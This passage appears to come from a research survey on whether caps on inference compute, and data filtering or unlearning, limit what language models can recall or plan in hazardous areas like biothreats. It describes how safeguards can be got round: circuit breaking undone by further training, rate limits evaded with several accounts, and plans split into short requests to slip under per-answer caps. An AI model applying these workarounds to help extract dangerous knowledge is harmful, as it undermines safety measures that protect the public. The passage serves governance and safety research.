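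Training can change a model's weights without adding information from outside the model. For example, TTRL, one method in that survey, trains a model on unlabeled test questions and uses the model's own sampled answers to decide what to reward. This can make the model more likely to give an answer it already stores, as reinforcement learning did on TriviaQA.

### Inferring a fact that the training text never stated

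A model can sometimes work out a missing fact from others it has stored. The best evidence comes from Pathirage and Srijomkwan, who also asked their news questions without giving the models a search tool. The five models declined to answer 43% to 77% of the questions. When they did answer, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four answers.

One question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on November 18, 2025. Indian markets usually quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram, so a model can answer "gold" without knowing that day's prices. Other questions may have been easier to guess because the wrong options were implausible or because earlier news had pointed to the event. The models also skipped some of the 200 questions, and their accuracy would probably have been lower if they had answered them all.

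Inferences like this take little computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right on 79% of the questions it answered, with at most 100 tokens of output for each. Combining several stored facts takes more computation, but often not much more. GPT-5's large gain on FRAMES took an average of 675 reasoning tokens. Inference is limited more by how far the stored facts narrow down the answer. If the question had named gold and asked how far its price fell that day, knowing how Indian markets quote metals would still leave hundreds of plausible amounts, and the model would have to search.

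## What a cap on inference compute removes and what it leaves

An inference compute cap limits how much computation a trained model may use per answer or per task. Because longer reasoning adds little to most models' recall, users can still get roughly everything a model knows under some caps, but not under others.

### Who wants to limit inference compute

Laws that use computing power to identify risky models usually count only training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026) compares this threshold with those in a since-revoked US executive order and an emerging UK code in *Beyond Training*, and finds that none of them attaches obligations to inference.

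The gap matters because, as Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each task. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference, and capability tests that give models large inference budgets, but does not propose a cap. Ord also notes that the code of practice for the EU AI Act already requires developers to account for inference compute. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, likewise treats test-time compute as a weakness of governance centered on training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute.

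In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that opposes building superintelligence, Aguirre (2023) describes neural networks as inherently unpredictable and largely unexplainable, and calls for hard global limits on computation. The example limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. Governments would prohibit any system above either limit until they agreed internationally to raise it. Computing clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote controller, and an international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

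Other proposals restrict training or research and leave public inference alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in 2026, suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve outside customers, so that less is left for automated AI research inside the companies. IFP, a think tank, would encourage companies to move resources toward inference and new applications if automated research became too risky. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research while preserving access to current AI. Under all three proposals, users could still have a model reason for as long as they were willing to pay for.

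### The argument and its premises

The findings on recall suggest an objection to relying on an inference cap for safety:

1. Training fixes what a model knows.
2. Recall does not depend on inference compute.
3. So a cap on inference compute leaves knowledge-bound capability untouched.

The first premise holds for a model working alone with fixed weights, except for facts it can infer from others it has stored. The premise fails once the model can search or read documents, because it can then state facts that are not stored in its weights.

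Developers can also use inference compute before release to change what a model recalls. In iterated distillation and amplification, as Ord describes it, a developer uses extra computation to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give those answers immediately, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It reached an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, and its final network still played at a professional level, 3,055, without search.

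Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. For recall, it could at most let a model immediately state facts it would otherwise reach by reasoning, because repeating the process adds no facts missing from the weights and training text. A cap on the inference compute of deployed models would not prevent this, because the computation happens during development. Aguirre's accounting rules would partly cover it, because they add the larger model's training compute to the total for any model distilled from it.

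The second premise is false as stated. A few hundred tokens of reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA. A weaker version holds for most of the tested models, which gain little recall from reasoning beyond the first few hundred tokens. Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest exception. Even this version covers only the length of the reasoning. Recall also depends on the model's size, and a larger model usually needs more inference compute for each token.

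The weaker version matters for Ord's example of a small model that makes up for less training with more inference. If developers scale model size and training text in proportion, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute has about one-thirtieth as many parameters. By Li's estimate of 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, the smaller model would lose about 24 points on questions about mostly obscure facts. In Li's tests, switching reasoning on added only 2.3 points on average. This rough calculation suggests that training compute remains a fair guide to how much a model knows, even when it is a poor guide to how well the model solves mathematics problems. A metric that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute would overrate the small model's knowledge.

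The conclusion also depends on what "knowledge-bound" covers. A moderate cap on reasoning leaves a model's ability to state single facts from memory nearly intact, but the argument doesn't extend to finding documents or combining facts into a plan.

### Six kinds of cap

Proposals to limit inference could restrict quite different things. The table gives the expected effect of each kind of cap.

| What the cap limits | Effect on closed-book recall | What it mainly cuts |
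|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, to a few hundred tokens per answer | Small loss in most tested models, often with fewer wrong answers | Long work in mathematics, coding and planning |
| Reasoning, to zero | Loss of facts the model reaches only by reasoning | Most work that needs written steps |
| Total tokens or tool calls per task | Little | Search and other long tasks for agents |
| Computation per token | Loss if developers make the whole model smaller | Large models |
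| Requests per user | Fewer questions, with the same accuracy on each | Bulk use |
| Speed of a whole computing cluster | Practically none at the level Aguirre suggests | Very large systems |

If a cap limited models to the reasoning length they use at low effort, GPT-5 would lose an estimated two or three points of accuracy on SimpleQA compared with high effort. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B would also give fewer wrong answers, which would make them more dependable sources of single facts. That would help ordinary users, but it would be a problem for a regulator who hopes to make a model less useful to someone looking for dangerous information. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, would become less accurate and give more wrong answers.

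The effect of a cap also depends on how it is enforced. A low effort setting lets a model complete a shorter chain of reasoning, while a hard limit can cut the reasoning off partway and lower accuracy, as the smallest budget did with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Banning reasoning entirely would reduce recall much more than capping it. GPT-5 would lose about a fifth of the facts in WikiProfile, and Gemini 3 Pro about 15%. Users would still get some of these facts with the right question, because Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model passed all four recall tests.

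Users could recover some of the benefit that a cap removes, even without any reasoning by the model. Filler text can provide part of the benefit of reasoning, and a cap on generated tokens would not count filler that the user types. A user could also ask the same question many times, collect the different answers and check each one elsewhere.

A cap on total tokens or tool calls mostly affects what a model can look up. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-OSS-20B was less than half as accurate with about two searches per question as with about 24. A closed-book answer takes no tool calls and very few tokens, so it would fit under almost any cap that left the model useful for other work.

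Developers could meet a strict limit on computation per token without releasing smaller models, which store less, by using a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token but loses little of its capacity for knowledge. To restrict stored knowledge reliably, a regulator would have to limit a model's total number of weights.

A cap on the compute used for each answer doesn't limit how many short questions a user can ask. Companies already limit the number of requests for commercial reasons. Ansari reports that Anthropic allows customers in its lowest paid tier 50 requests per minute, or 72,000 a day. Customers in the highest standard tier may send 4,000 a minute, or nearly 5.8 million a day. A limit low enough to stop someone from collecting a few hundred facts would make the service useless to most businesses, and a determined user could get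 around it by opening several accounts.

**Speed of a cluster.** Aguirre's proposed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster would not affect recall. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs roughly 200 billion operations to process each token. At full efficiency, a cluster running at the limit could produce 500 million tokens per second, or a million 500-token answers every second. The proposal is meant to prevent superintelligence, not to restrict what current models can tell people, so this is not a flaw in it.

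Regulators could enforce several of these caps on commercial services with existing tools. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter tokens for each request, count reasoning tokens separately, and limit the rate of requests. In principle, the companies could also use logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates to tell recall from reasoning, though none of the four exposes such logs to customers.

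These tools depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also ignore a cap that a company applies to its own service.

### Token counts under a cap of 10,000

Suppose a regulator allows 10,000 tokens per task, counting everything the model reads and writes. The table compares this allowance with the tokens that several tasks from earlier experiments would use. The token counts exclude the short question and are based on about 1.3 tokens per word.

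| Task | Approximate tokens | Times it fits into 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini answers a SimpleQA question at low effort | 300 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini answers a SimpleQA question at high effort | 3,300 | 3 |
| GPT-5 answers a FRAMES question at low effort | 675 | 14 |
| A model reads one typical document from BrowseComp-Plus | 7,000 | 1 |
| A model reads all the evidence for one BrowseComp-Plus question | 40,000 | 0 |

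The cap would not affect single-fact questions at either effort level. It would also leave room for most multi-hop questions that a model can answer from memory. But a search agent could read only one typical document before it had to answer.

A tighter cap of 500 tokens would rule out high effort for GPT-5 mini. This would matter little on SimpleQA, where Zhao and colleagues found that the extra reasoning led to more wrong answers and did not consistently improve accuracy.

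Suppose instead that the limit applies to a user's total consumption, say 3.3 million tokens a month. The user could ask GPT-5 mini 1,000 questions at high effort or 11,000 at low effort. At the low-effort accuracy of 22%, the 11,000 questions would yield about 2,400 right answers. If accuracy at high effort is about the same, the 1,000 questions would yield about 220. A limit on total tokens therefore gives users a reason to ask many short questions. But the 11,000 low-effort questions would also yield about 4,500 wrong answers, which the user would have to distinguish from the right ones.

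### Removing knowledge from the weights

A regulator or developer who wants to limit the facts a model can recall about a dangerous subject has to change the model's weights. Developers can remove text on the subject before training (data filtering) or train the finished model to suppress what it has learned (usually called unlearning).

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about biological threats filtered out. The filter used a list of terms to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strongest version removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

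O'Brien and colleagues tested the result on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and measured the probability it assigned to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

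For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the model trained on ordinary text. This method disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject but not of other text. At first it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, its knowledge of the subject quickly returned. The model could not have learned the missing facts from that text, so they must still have been in its weights. In WikiProfile's terms, circuit breaking had made the model fail to recall facts it still encoded.

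The same further training did not bring the knowledge back in filtered models, which had much less to recover. When the researchers deliberately trained them on biological threat material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards. Someone can still teach a filtered model the subject, but they need enough text containing the knowledge as well as enough computation.

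In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on the filtered data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

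The effect grew with model size across the range tested, which is encouraging, but that range ends far below the size of current commercial models. Models with token filtering also did slightly worse on biology, a neighboring subject, but the filtering did not affect other science subjects.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU. Restoring the largest model's normal performance on medical text took 13 times as much further training after the most thorough form of token filtering as after RMU, and the gap widened as models grew. Token filtering did not make it harder to train models to refuse medical questions, but the model trained with document filtering refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

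A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through search or that a user pastes in, which matters for the argument about caps. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions together with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a passage containing the answer.

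O'Brien and colleagues add that search tools give a model limited power to help an attacker, because the attacker could run the same searches. This argument is most convincing when one search finds the answer, and less so for questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus, which can take an agent dozens of searches and a person hours.

A company offering a commercial service could therefore combine data filtering, which reduces what the model can state from memory, with a cap on tool calls, which reduces what it can collect from elsewhere. It could also let only trusted researchers connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. For an open-weight model, only the filtering would remain, because whoever runs the model can give it any documents and any number of searches.

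Filtering may also not work as intended. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that one implementation was ineffective for GPT-OSS, and that it is unclear whether filtering can separate closely related skills such as attacking computer systems and defending them. Models can also infer facts from related information in their training text, so removing every document that states a fact may leave enough clues to work it out. A model that can reason has a better chance of doing so. A cap on reasoning might make filtering more effective in such cases, though none of these experiments tests that.

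### Tests of hazardous knowledge at different efforts

Nearly all the evidence on how reasoning length affects recall comes from harmless questions about awards, albums and history. Few published tests of hazardous knowledge appear to report results for one model at several reasoning efforts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is more typical in giving results for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort only, with 86.3% on WMDP-Bio and 73.3% on WMDP-Chem. Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason before it answers, scored 86.4% and 76.5% on the same tests.

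These scores show that a model can do well on such tests without long reasoning, but not how GPT-OSS-120B would do at low effort. Llama 4 Maverick has more than three times as many total parameters, so greater stored knowledge could make up for the lack of reasoning.

Developers could fill this gap fairly easily. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that automatically graded questions with fixed answers make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Running the same questions with reasoning off, at low effort and at high effort would mainly take more computing time.

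The results would need careful interpretation because a model may refuse more or fewer questions when it reasons for longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) recommends looking at accuracy without refusals as well as raw accuracy and the refusal rate. Small tests would also miss small effects. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, has only 107 questions without images, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of over 9 points.

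The effect of a cap also depends on the kind of question. WMDP-Bio mostly tests facts and concepts, and its scores may change little with reasoning effort. A troubleshooting question requires the model to infer from symptoms why an experiment failed, so it is probably more like a medical exam question than a SimpleQA question. The medical models that Huang and colleagues trained kept improving up to a budget of about 4,000 tokens, so a cap of a few hundred tokens might lower troubleshooting scores more than SimpleQA results suggest.

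### Planning and troubleshooting

Knowing facts is seldom enough to cause serious harm. Someone also has to choose an approach, order the steps and work out why a step failed. According to the Beam report, even the Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. If long reasoning helps mainly with planning and troubleshooting, a cap on inference compute could reduce the danger while leaving recall unchanged.

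SecureBio tested recent OpenAI models and found that they regularly steered sensitive questions toward safer answers and had blind spots on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. Its testers still considered the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern, partly because the models were strong at high-level reasoning and partly because the testers had not checked how easily users could bypass the safeguards. An expert may already know most of the facts, so a model's reasoning could matter more to them than its factual recall.

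It is unclear how much a cap would weaken planning. Ord expects extra inference to help most when people can check a solution objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and when a task involves many steps or takes people a long time. Planning laboratory work is long and has many steps, but often nobody can check the plan without doing the experiment. Longer reasoning may improve the plan or may only reinforce an early mistake, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B on factual questions.

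One benchmark provides weak evidence that spending more does not always help. LatchBio tested agents built from 22 combinations of models and supporting software on biosecurity questions, such as what a new variant of a pathogen does. Cost predicted accuracy poorly, and several cheap combinations passed more than 40% of the tests, while the best passed 50.3%. But these results compare different models, and a good, cheap model may still do worse with less computation. The tests also covered interpreting biological data rather than planning an attack.

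Ord points to a risk in the other direction. An attacker may need high performance on only a few tasks and can afford to spend heavily on each, so inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for those tasks. A cap would address this risk directly for models that companies host. It would help most with tasks that depend on long reasoning or search, and least when the attacker needs only a single fact that the model already stores.

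A user can also divide a plan into short requests. With a limit of 500 tokens per answer, the user could ask for an outline, then for details of each step, and paste the earlier answers into each new request. The model could then build on its previous answers, much as it builds on earlier steps when it reasons at length, while the user decided what to ask next. Experts would find this easier than beginners, who may not know which step to ask about or notice when an answer is wrong. To limit planning by experts, a company would have to cap the computation used for a whole project, which would require identifying the user's requests for that project over days or weeks.
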